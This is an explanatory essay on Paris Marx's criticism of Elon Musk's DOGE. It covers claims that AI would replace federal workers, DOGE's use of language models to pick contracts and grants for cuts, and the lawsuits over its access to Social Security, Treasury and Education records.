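# Paris Marx on DOGE, Elon Musk and AI in the US Federal Government

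## Who Paris Marx is, what DOGE was, and where he commented on it

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. During 2025 he commented repeatedly on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that President Donald Trump created on 20 January 2025. The public associated it mainly with Elon Musk, the billionaire who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Marx described DOGE as a programme of austerity, meaning cuts to public spending and services. He argued that its promoters presented the cuts as modernisation and told the public that artificial intelligence (AI) would do the work of the people who lost their jobs.

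### Marx and his outlets

Marx commented on DOGE as a critic of the technology industry and had no background as a reporter on the federal government. NBC News, CBC News, *Jacobin* and *Tribune* have published him, according to the Real News Network, a US news outlet that interviewed him about DOGE. His first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), is about Silicon Valley's failed plans to remake transport. His biography on the System Crash website mentions a second book in progress, about data centres.

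Marx hosted *System Crash*, a weekly news podcast, with Brian Merchant, a former *Los Angeles Times* columnist, from November 2024 to the middle of 2025. The alliance between Trump and Musk was the main subject of the first full episode, on 22 November 2024, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast System Crash*. By December Marx was writing about Musk's ties to the far right abroad, so he had a settled and unfavourable opinion of Musk before DOGE existed.

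Marx approached DOGE with the view that technology cannot be separated from politics, because people with their own interests decide what to build and whom it will serve. *Road to Nowhere* applies this view to the car. Marx told Real News viewers that car makers, oil companies and allied businesses worked together to make American communities depend on driving because they all benefited. He thought DOGE's promoters were passing off a political choice about the size of the state as "inherently a technological problem".

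### DOGE from 2025 to late 2026

In late 2024, before his second term began, Trump picked Musk and the businessman Vivek Ramaswamy to lead DOGE together, and they promised that it would disband by 4 July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). Musk first talked of cutting $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $7 trillion. He later halved the target, as the *New York Times* reporter David Fahrenthold recalled in WBUR's *DOGE didn't save taxpayers $1 trillion, after all*, a January 2026 radio programme.

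*DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, is the best guide to the legal structure. On inauguration day Trump signed Executive Order 14158, which renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology team founded in 2014 under President Obama, as the US DOGE Service. The order moved the team out of the Office of Management and Budget, made it a free-standing unit of the president's office, and created a temporary organisation inside it, due to end on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was never a cabinet department. The name also covered small teams inside the agencies. Further orders in February required agency heads to prepare large-scale layoffs and to work with those teams on hiring plans, regulations, contracts and grants.

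Musk was a senior adviser in the White House Office and never held a post in the DOGE Service. He was a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in a year and who often keep outside business interests. Trump said in February 2025, however, that Musk led the whole effort. Amy Gleason was the DOGE Service's acting administrator from 18 February, but Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress in June that Steve Davis, Musk's de facto deputy, had led it. Marx spoke in April of Musk "heading up this agency", which misdescribes Musk's legal post but matches what Trump had said.

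Small groups of DOGE staff, many of them young and new to government, went into agencies and looked for things to cancel. According to Fahrenthold, a DOGE recruit at the Department of Veterans Affairs searched its contracts for words such as "consulting" and sent a list of hundreds to the department's leaders, who ordered the cancellations. About four hours later, officials were telling staff to stop, because the list included contracts for hospital laundry and for services that cancer research depended on.

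By January 2026 DOGE's website claimed savings of $215 billion. Fahrenthold and his colleagues checked the 13 largest items and found that all were wrong. Some cancelled contracts appeared twice. In other cases DOGE had lowered a contract's ceiling, the most the government could spend under it, and counted the difference as a saving, although the change did not affect actual spending.

Federal spending meanwhile rose by 6 percent to $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the deficit grew by 12 percent to $2 trillion, according to *Why Did DOGE Exist?* (Noah, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on Congressional Budget Office figures. Much of the budget goes to Medicare, Social Security, debt interest and defence, which DOGE could not easily cut or Trump had promised to spare. DOGE's cuts fell on the rest, and some were very deep. The US Agency for International Development,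 which had run much of America's foreign aid, all but disappeared. The totals contradict DOGE's promises about savings, but they are weaker evidence against Marx's talk of austerity, because he was complaining about the public services that lost money and staff.

Musk left at the end of May 2025, and Davis left the same month. *Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026), an editor's column in the journal *Documents to the People*, cites a press conference on 30 May as its source for Musk's departure. Its author knew of no formal document or press release recording that departure.

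In November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE had disbanded with eight months of its mandate left. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" because it was no longer a "centralized entity", and that his agency had taken over many of its functions (Nusca, *DOGE is…dead?*, 2025). Legally, the temporary organisation lasted until 4 July 2026, and GAO notes that Trump's order does not call for the wider DOGE Service to close.

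GAO also counted 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the president's office between 20 January 2025 and 31 January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left those posts by the end of that period. The count covers everyone employed by the DOGE Service, so it probably includes technologists who had worked for the old Digital Service. It leaves out people who served only in a team at an agency. By late July 2026, ten agencies had not supplied the information GAO asked for.

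The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government that month. Gavin Kliger was chief data officer at the Pentagon. Jeremy Lewin, who had overseen much of the dismantling of the aid agency, was directing the State Department's foreign assistance. Others worked at the National Design Studio, a White House unit of about 100 people that redesigns government websites under Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia. Its chief engineer, Edward Coristine, had worked for DOGE at 19.

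Many former DOGE staff have gone into business. Political Wire's *Musk’s DOGE Army Now Profits From Government* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report of 12 October 2026 on former staff who were building companies that draw on government money or use what they had learned in Washington. Two others, Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox, launched a venture called Special in June 2026 to buy companies and use AI to cut waste in them. Davis and other Musk allies helped fund it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Allies Back Ex-DOGE Staffers Trying to Use AI to Cut Waste* (2026). According to Noah's article, DOGE's staff had wanted a share of public money from the start, but their later careers are weak evidence of their earlier motives.

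### Marx's commentary in date order

Marx's long interviews about DOGE date from February to April 2025, when Musk was still in Washington. In them, Marx judges its first hundred days and guesses at what would follow. Some are available as transcripts or printed text. For the podcasts, the published show notes list the date, guest and topic, but they don't establish what Marx said about the topic.

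Marx did not take part in the *System Crash* episode "Elon Musk's Digital Coup and the Future of the Internet", released on 7 February. He was away that week, and the writer Cory Doctorow took his place, according to the notes on My Podcast Data.

The following week, apparently on Thursday 13 February, Marx joined a livestream on The Real News Network, and the full transcript is the richest source for his views. The livestream was prompted by the shutdown of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that polices consumer finance. Marx called the bureau "low-hanging fruit" because the right had disliked it for years. The host, Maximillian Alvarez, asked how much Musk and Trump's actions differed from what they said they were doing. Marx answered that the two differed greatly, since they talked about efficiency while carrying out "a major austerity program". He made his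 argument about AI and federal staff in the same answer.

The word "technofascist", which recurs in the programme, is the host Alvarez's. Alvarez also asked whether this was a "capitalist coup by the big tech oligarchy" that would rewire society to fit the industry's needs. Marx accepted the idea, replying "Yeah, absolutely", and went on in his own terms.

*System Crash* covered Musk's growing power over the government on 14 February, in the episode "Silicon Valley Enters Its Imperial Era", and DOGE's email to federal workers on 28 February. Between those dates, Marx interviewed Makena Kelly of *WIRED* in The Nation's *How DOGE Is Remaking the US Government* (2025), an episode of *Tech Won't Save Us*. That podcast covered DOGE again on 27 March. For much of March, *System Crash* ran a series on Musk's past at PayPal, SpaceX and Tesla.

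At about the same time, the German news site netzpolitik.org published an interview with Marx, Nguyen's *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*. Marx admitted that he had not foreseen how much influence Musk would have. He described the administration as carrying out Project 2025, the plan for a conservative administration published by the Heritage Foundation and allied groups, and he named "capturing government data" as one of the goals that Musk and the tech industry shared with it. He did not explain in the interview what he expected from data consolidation, which joins records held by separate agencies so that officials can search them together. When asked whether he would call what was happening a hostile takeover of the government, he neither adopted nor rejected the phrase.

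In April the Canadian writer Naomi Klein interviewed Marx for the media company Zeteo. Zeteo titled the interview *Silicon Valley’s AI Coup*, while Klein titled her own notice of 14 April *How AI is Draining our Real World* (2025). The interview's blurb also contains the phrase "AI-first". The headline and blurb alone don't establish that Marx used either "AI coup" or "AI-first". At the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, an AI-first strategy meant building the agency's work around AI tools. Many of the tools at issue were generative AI, which produces text, code or images.

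The word "fascism" can be linked more directly to Marx. On 17 April, his show *Tech Won't Save Us* released a recording of a talk he had given in Auckland on Silicon Valley's alliance with Trump. The Nation's *Digital Sovereignty in a Time of Rising Fascism* (2025) has the same title as that episode, which had no other guest.

On 25 April he spoke on *System Crash* with Geoff Dembicki, an editor at the climate news site DeSmog, about a conference where Canadian conservatives had discussed a DOGE of their own. He used the material five days later in Democracy Now!'s *DOGE Is Going Global*, which is available as a rush transcript. Marx said there that Musk's reputation as a technology genius had helped to "legitimize this right-wing program", one that Project 2025 had laid out beforehand. Sahil Lavingia, who worked for DOGE at Veterans Affairs, made a similar point to Vittoria Elliott of *WIRED*.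 She recounted on WBUR that he had told her DOGE was a convenient scapegoat for the most unpopular parts of Trump's agenda.

Marx also predicted on Democracy Now! that the right in other countries would try to copy DOGE. His example was Build Canada, a group founded by Canadian technology executives. Its head had recently denied wanting a DOGE, which Marx took as a sign of how toxic the name had become. Two days after the broadcast, *System Crash* released an episode about Mark Carney's election as prime minister, titled "Canada Rejects DOGE".

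The *System Crash* episode of 6 June covered Musk's departure and put the word "exit" in quotation marks. By then Marx was speaking more about alternatives to American technology. That was the subject of his 2025 talk at the re:publica conference in Germany, which re:publica's *Paris Marx* summarises as a call for Europe to end its dependence on US companies. Bleyer-Simon (2025), *Glimpses Into Another Tech*, an interview with Marx that the *Green European Journal* published on 12 June, has the same theme. The *Disconnect* essay that Democracy Now! recommended to its audience, "Canada's tech executives aren't scared of Mark Carney", was also about Canada. *Tech Won't Save Us* has since covered Britain, in an episode where Will Dunn of the *New Statesman* discusses the British government's growing reliance on AI.

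## The claim that AI would replace federal workers

Marx made his case about AI in one long answer on The Real News Network, a little over three weeks after DOGE began. He started with an old complaint on the American right, that the government is full of fraud, waste and "useless bureaucrats". If that is true, an agency can lose most of its staff and carry on as before. Musk seemed to have shown this at Twitter, where he laid off most of the company and kept the site running. Marx said people often compared what DOGE was attempting to what Musk had done there.

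The complaint leaves open what happens if the staff were doing something useful. According to Marx, the promise about AI allowed officials to answer that the cuts were acceptable because technology would "fill the gap". The public would then argue about whether software could deliver a service instead of whether the government should cut it. Marx called this the use of technology as "a form of power" against federal workers and the public. He expected the cuts to spread to Medicare and Social Security.

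Marx argued that talk of AI nearing human ability was deceptive, calling much of it "bullshit", and that it helped officials push through cuts they already wanted. His claim about politics could be true even if he was wrong about AI's abilities. Even if AI could have done every job the government cut, officials who wanted a smaller state for other reasons could have used that fact to avoid defending their choice. Evidence against the political claim would be agencies trying the tools on real work first, and then cutting the posts that the tools had made unnecessary.

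Others made similar arguments that month. Adam Johnson, a media critic on the same livestream, called AI a "moral laundromat", because firing people sounds less cruel if a machine will take over their work. Johnson thought everybody knew the promise was false, whereas Marx thought its promoters wanted people to believe it. Four days earlier, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio had argued in *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) that AI only had to seem a plausible rival to civil servants for long enough to dislodge them, even if it was not good at government work. Salvaggio also predicted that the resulting systems would fail and cause a national crisis, but Marx's argument doesn't depend on that prediction.

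The April interview with Naomi Klein adds less than its publicity suggests. Klein, not Marx, said that the plan for the departing workers seemed to be "to replace them with chatbots". Zeteo quotes Marx on a growing alliance between Silicon Valley and right-wing groups that wanted to "gut a lot of the social spending". That quote fits Marx's political claim but doesn't address what chatbots can do.

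### Chatbots and staff emails

Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, ran the technology arm of the General Services Administration, where the AI-first strategy took shape. In a recorded meeting that Salvaggio quotes, Shedd told his new team that many programmes would still have to exist as the government shrank, and called this a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". The remark is good evidence for Marx's claim, since a senior official assumed the government would shrink and proposed automation as the way to cope. However, Shedd was also trying to motivate a room of technologists, and he told them that demand for their services would soar.

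The agency's chatbot, GSAi, was more modest. *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that about 1,500 employees had access to it, and that an internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, summarise text and write code. Such a tool may let an office manage with fewer people, but it does not run federal buildings or award contracts.

DOGE's February email asked federal workers to list about five things they had accomplished in the previous week. NBC News reported that officials expected to feed the replies into a large language model to judge whether each person's work was essential. Software used that way would help choose which workers to dismiss rather than do their work. NBC was describing a plan, so its report is poor evidence that a model decided anyone's dismissal.

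### AI in the choice of cuts

There is much better evidence about a tool that Sahil Lavingia wrote for DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Lavingia was a software engineer with no background in health care or government. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, he started on 17 March 2025 and wrote the tool's first version the next day, with AI helping him code. Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Lavingia put the department's total at 90,000 contracts, while the department says it has 76,000.

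His program gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked it to pick out services the department could do without, except those that directly supported patient care. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts for such services "MUNCHABLE".

The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also marked a core part of the department's own purchasing system and an internet service contract as dispensable. ProPublica blamed the mistake about the internet contract on unclear and conflicting instructions.

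The experts ProPublica consulted attributed some errors to the old OpenAI models available at the department. Newer models would not have fixed the rest, because the opening pages of a contract contain little detail and Lavingia's instructions did not specify which services the law requires. The instructions also did not account for how much a doctor's work depends on people who never meet a patient.

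Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to follow its output blindly. He maintained that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and the department said its own experts did several rounds of review. But many staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

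ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the department had cancelled. One paid for the upkeep of a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused those cancellations, and the department's poor records make it hard to find out whether it did. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had disclosed.

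The Veterans Affairs case supports Marx's low opinion of DOGE's AI, but only partly supports his account of AI replacing federal workers. Lavingia's tool was meant to find outside contracts to cut, and his code suggested that department staff would take over some of the work. Officials were also aiming to remove about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 employees, and they have not explained how the two plans fit together. Documents obtained by ProPublica show that DOGE officials proposed in March to consolidate the benefits claims office by relying more on AI. That is closer to what Marx described, although it was only a proposal.

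At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship and museums, AI took over a judgement that experienced officials would normally make. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants. Court papers reported by Fortune (2026) show that the cuts were worth more than $100 million, about half of the agency's yearly budget. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE ran the cuts. Fox pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

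The method flagged a museum's $350,000 grant for new heating and air conditioning. Officials using ChatGPT also labelled an anthology of short fiction by Soviet Jewish writers about the Holocaust as DEI, PBS News reported. Nobody had told Fox to use a language model, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*, which relies on a reporter who watched his deposition. In this case, at least, Fox seems to have used ChatGPT as a personal shortcut rather than as part of a larger AI strategy.

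Marx had said that officials would present a political decision as a technical one, and government lawyers tried to do this in court. They suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the government. Judge Colleen McMahon compared this to a comedian's old excuse, "The devil made me do it", in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. She found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and that nobody had meaningfully checked the answers.

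McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

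In *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that DOGE introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", intending to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They accept that AI could help to find obsolete rules and tidy legal language. But because DOGE had already decided on mass repeal, they see the software as a tool for people with a partisan aim. They give no results from it, and the 50 percent target is better evidence of DOGE's intentions than of the software's quality.

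### Staff losses and savings

According to GAO, nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies during 2025, and the agencies hired about 127,000, some of them temporarily. Their combined workforce fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026), also using federal data, gives a smaller fall of about 216,000 for 2025.

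About 65 percent of the departures came in the second half of the year, when people who had accepted deferred resignation left the payroll. Under that scheme, employees agreed to resign at a later date and could stop working until then while receiving full pay. This paid leave cost $6.7 billion in 2025, according to another GAO study reported in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). The $9.5 billion in ABC's headline covers all federal employees whom the government paid not to work.

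The scheme matters to Marx's argument because employees decided for themselves whether to take the offer. An agency that planned to hand particular tasks to AI would have started with those tasks, but this scheme removed whoever was willing to go, including people whose work no software could do.

Agencies later replaced 20,600 of the people who had left through deferred resignation, according to an analysis covered in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management disputed the findings and added that, by the same analysis, agencies had not replaced about 85 percent of those who left. That figure doesn't show that AI took over their work. Colleagues or contractors may have taken it on, or the agencies may have stopped doing it.

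A smaller payroll saves money, but much less than DOGE promised. Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the savings at about $41 billion a year in an estimate for The Center Square, a news service. That is just over 2 percent of the federal deficit.

DOGE's other claimed savings are much harder to trust. On 7 July 2026, its "Wall of Receipts" website listed $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases alone. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. The auditors looked closely at 31 contracts and 12 grants. FedScoop reported that they had to work backwards from the published numbers to find out how DOGE had calculated them.

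In one entry, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract it never cancelled, Freking (2026) reported in *DOGE seems to have hallucinated government savings*. The contract was for computer services at the Defense Health Agency, whose officials had talked DOGE out of the cut. DOGE also claimed $4 billion from an Air Force contract that the Air Force had reduced by $3.75 billion, according to Washington Technology's *GAO to DOGE* (2026), and officials could not explain the difference. The $110 billion in savings that DOGE claims is therefore unverified.

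### What has changed since February 2025

AI has improved a lot since Marx spoke. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent.

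Marx mocked the idea that AI was approaching human ability. This has aged badly as a forecast, because within two years an AI agent was matching professionals on two in five freelance projects. His view holds up much better as a description of the AI that officials had in early 2025. That year, 378,000 federal workers left, and the best agent tested in October could complete only about one project in forty to a professional standard.

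Under deferred resignation, the government neither kept people in their jobs until AI tools were ready nor decided which tasks the tools would take over. A government betting on AI's progress would have done at least the second, which undercuts the possible defence that DOGE made such a bet and that it has paid off. Better AI could still help agencies recover from the losses, in which case the damage to services may not last as long as Marx feared. Federal jobs also differ from freelance projects, since many involve legal authority, confidential records and dealing with the public over months or years.

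Improvements in AI weaken the political half of Marx's argument less. A current model would probably read the value of a Veterans Affairs contract correctly. Given Fox's prompt, it might also have sorted the humanities grants more accurately. But McMahon objected to the test DOGE applied and to DOGE's lack of authority, and greater accuracy would not have fixed either problem. In February 2025, Salvaggio had advised critics not to base their case on the limits of particular systems, because the industry would keep raising expectations. Marx's argument would have been easier to defend if he had followed that advice.

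### The case for better government technology

Schneier and Sanders agree with Marx that the problem with DOGE was its aims. But they disagree with him about the technology, which they see as separable from the people who develop and profit from it. They warn that if the left treats AI as the property of big technology companies, it will give up a tool that its opponents will use to gain power.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI translation could help people who struggle with English to use public services. Software could also do a first review of the documents in Social Security disability claims. They say 30,000 people die each year while waiting for a decision on these claims. Immigration judges, who face a backlog of millions of cases, could hand some of their routine work to software. Schneier and Sanders want agencies to disclose each use of AI in detail, as Canada requires, and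 independent inspectors to enforce the rules.

These are proposals, not results, but they show a limit to Marx's argument. He was attacking AI as an excuse for removing staff, whereas software that helps a disability examiner get through more files still needs the examiner. Schneier and Sanders themselves write that DOGE's cuts may double the number of deaths among people waiting for benefits.

Civic technologists had been pressing for reform long before DOGE. Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found the US Digital Service, argued in *Recoding America* (2023) that layers of rules and procedure stop agencies from building services that work, and that the government needs more technical skill of its own. Her criticism lends some support to DOGE's promoters, because federal technology often did work badly, but it also makes their treatment of the Digital Service hard to defend. That team existed to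 give agencies technical help, and Schneier and Sanders say a constructive DOGE would have used it to coordinate the thousands of AI projects already under way across the government.

Marx discussed the subject with two of the team's former engineers, Kate Green and a guest identified only as Milo, in Tech Won't Save Us' *DOGE Is Gutting the US Digital Service*. The show notes say they discussed how DOGE was dismantling the service and what this meant for "really improving service delivery in government". David Fahrenthold told WBUR that Musk's circle deliberately ignored a large library of existing work on government inefficiency, including GAO reports, because they expected to find things nobody else had found.

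## Access to government data and the fear of surveillance

Marx said much less about government data than about AI and federal jobs. His most direct statement was the phrase "capturing government data" in the netzpolitik.org interview, which came straight after "expanding AI capabilities". He may have meant that the industry wanted the data for its AI, but he didn't say so. The claim that Musk had access to the private information of almost all US citizens comes from Nguyen's introduction, not from Marx.

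The notes to Marx and Merchant's *What Elon Musk’s “Exit” From White House Really Means*, the *System Crash* episode of 6 June 2025, list "Palantir's mass data collection on Americans" as a topic but do not record what either host said about it. Palantir is a data analysis company that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Marx and Klein also discussed reports that the administration was using AI to help deport pro-Palestinian students, but the remarks Zeteo quotes from Marx are not about data.

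These remarks are too brief to test as a forecast of surveillance, but one can still ask whether DOGE captured government data and what its staff did with it.

### What the records contain and what the law allows

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, holds bank account numbers, citizenship status, tax information and medical history. Its files cover nearly everyone in the country, according to the appeals court opinion in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). Tax returns show a person's income and dependants, and student-loan files often include the finances of a borrower's parents. The Office of Personnel Management keeps background checks, medical files and bank details for federal employees, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Judge*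 (2026).

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate. It bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers employees of the agency that holds the records, if they need them for their work. Much of the litigation over DOGE therefore concerned why its staff needed the records. Agencies must also keep records secure, and must publish a notice and take comments before changing how they use the records.

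Linked databases can be used in ways that no single database can. An immigration file may show that someone has no right to stay in the country but list an old address, while a health or tax record lists the current one. An official who can search both knows where to send an arrest team.

Critics of DOGE often conflated access to government data with copying it, consolidating it and using it in AI systems. Proof of access alone does not prove any of the others. Access lets someone open a record, while copying puts the record on another machine, where the agency may lose track of it. Consolidation joins the records of separate agencies. Use in AI systems can mean analysing records with an existing model or training a new model on them.

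### Treasury payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service sends out most federal payments, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries. One DOGE employee had access to three of its payment systems in January and February 2025, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). The employee could view, copy and print the data. The bureau also mistakenly let the employee create, change and delete data in one system for a short time. MeriTalk's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems Created IT Security Risks* reported that GAO found no evidence of any changes.

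GAO did not name the employee. According to Government Executive (2026), the details match Marko Elez, who resigned on 6 February 2025 after reporters found his racist posts and who later worked for DOGE at other agencies. The employee had neither completed the required security training nor signed the Treasury's rules for using its systems.

A DOGE employee also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. Bureau officials told GAO this was "low risk" because the list contained no Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth. FedScoop reported that they said they had discussed it with their Privacy Office but could not document that the office agreed. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau accepted three and took no position on the others.

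The audit confirms that DOGE had access and that one of its staff shared data improperly. It does not support the fear that DOGE tampered with payments, although for a time one employee could have done so.

### Education Department records

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that DOGE staff had put Education Department records into AI software to look for spending to cut. If the report is right, they used a model to analyse the records, which is different from training a model on them. DOGE also analysed records this way when choosing cuts elsewhere.

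The lawsuits did not settle whether this happened. A University of California student association sued early over DOGE's access to the department's data, but the judge refused an emergency order, in part because the students might be able to claim damages later. In a second case, unions and a group of veterans won an injunction covering Education, Treasury and personnel records. A panel of the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, overturned that injunction in August 2025.

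The panel reasoned that when plaintiffs must win on several independent points, their chances on each should be multiplied together. With a 75 percent chance on each of five points, they would have only about a 24 percent chance of winning on all five. In an April 2026 opinion by Heytens and colleagues, the full court rejected this method because judges can't measure such odds precisely and the points may not be independent. But it refused to rehear the unions' case, according to Mealey's *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026), so the injunction was not reinstated.

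GAO spent 18 months auditing how six agencies had protected their data from misuse by DOGE. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that Education, the CFPB and two others gave GAO incomplete information, while Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration did not take part. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported that GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access at the six. Withholding records does not prove that anyone misused them, but it means the audit cannot rule out the *Post*'s report about Education.

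### Social Security records

DOGE's access to Social Security data led to the longest court fight and the most detailed admissions. Early in 2025, DOGE staff asked for access that agency officials considered unprecedented. Career officials resigned after a standoff, and a new acting head granted the access. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. On 20 March, Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily barred DOGE from personal records, and in April she issued a preliminary injunction.

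In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction during the appeal in an unsigned three-paragraph order, according to SCOTUSblog. The dissent argued that the government had not shown that waiting would seriously harm it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The order restored DOGE's access to the records but did not finally decide whether that access was lawful.

That summer Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE had copied agency data to a cloud system without the usual security or independent oversight. An internal assessment had estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect", according to the Democratic senator Gary Peters in *Peters Letter to SSA Commissioner*. The estimate shows how worried the agency's own staff were, but it is not evidence that a breach occurred.

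On 16 January 2026 the government corrected what it had told Hollander. Swift's *AFSCME v. SSA* (2026), a letter from the plaintiffs' lawyer to the appeals court, reproduces the filing. It contains these admissions about the DOGE team at Social Security:

- On 3 March 2025 a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis, Musk's deputy. The agency believes that the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. It could not open the file, and does not know whether Davis had the password.
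- From 7 to 17 March, members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server that the agency had not approved. The agency could not find out what they had shared or whether the data was still there.
- On the morning of 24 March, four days after Hollander's order, a member searched personal records. The agency cut off the team's access at about noon.
- The same day, a member sent a political group a signed "Voter Data Agreement". The group wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in some states.

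The filing supports Borges's earlier account of the use of Cloudflare, but it does not mention the larger cloud copy he alleged.

The agency's head, Frank Bisignano, told the Senate in a February letter that there was no evidence that the political group had received any data. Bisignano (2026) described a search of the team's emails and a forensic examination of the hardware used by the people involved. This is somewhat reassuring, but his agency was investigating itself and had already failed to trace the data on Cloudflare.

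In March, a second whistleblower made a more serious allegation, saying that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have two highly sensitive databases and planned to share the information with his new employer. Kornfield, Dwoskin and Rein (2026) reported in *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data* that the agency's inspector general was investigating. In April, Judge Wilkinson, one of the appeals judges, warned against treating the complaint as true before anyone had tested it.

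On 10 April 2026 the full appeals court vacated Hollander's injunction, though a majority agreed that the plaintiffs had a right to sue. The government had argued that it made no difference which officials saw the records. The court compared the case to a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, and held that the intrusion is itself a harm, even if nobody misuses the information.

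The plaintiffs lost the injunction because they had not shown that the harm was irreparable. A court could later award damages or order DOGE to destroy the data. The judges called the January admissions "alarming" but did not weigh them, because Hollander did not have them when she ruled.

Hollander (2026) then allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. The government objected that there was nothing left to decide because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. On 26 June she refused to withdraw her order, and the inquiry covers claims that DOGE ignored her earlier rulings, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

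### Linking the databases

No one disputes that the government has joined some records. The clearest example is SAVE, a Homeland Security system that agencies have used since 1986 to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. In 2025 the department, with DOGE's help, connected it to Social Security's records and allowed bulk searches.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) explains how SAVE checks voters' citizenship. A state election office uploads voters' names with their birth dates or Social Security numbers. SAVE passes them to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends Homeland Security each person's full Social Security number and citizenship status. If SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the state must ask that person for proof.

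Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* that by April 2026 the government had checked more than 60 million voters against the system's joined records and flagged 21,000 as possible noncitizens. Some of them were citizens. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and has been a citizen since his teens, was flagged because of outdated records. He lost his Texas registration when he did not answer a letter in time, and later got it back by showing his passport.

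Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled on 22 June 2026 that the overhaul broke the Privacy Act and other laws. On 25 September the Supreme Court put her ruling on hold by six votes to three. The majority thought the privacy claims would probably fail, because a 1996 immigration law lets Homeland Security receive citizenship information despite other legal limits. The government may use the system while the appeal continues.

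Fears about Palantir concern a much wider linking of records. The company's Foundry software organises and analyses records from different sources. On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share data with one another. An opinion piece in The Brooklyn Rail (2025) reported that by June the government had spent $113 million on Palantir since Trump took office, not counting a larger new Pentagon contract. In a report quoted by Common Dreams, the *New York Times* asked whether Trump might compile a "master list" of personal information on Americans.

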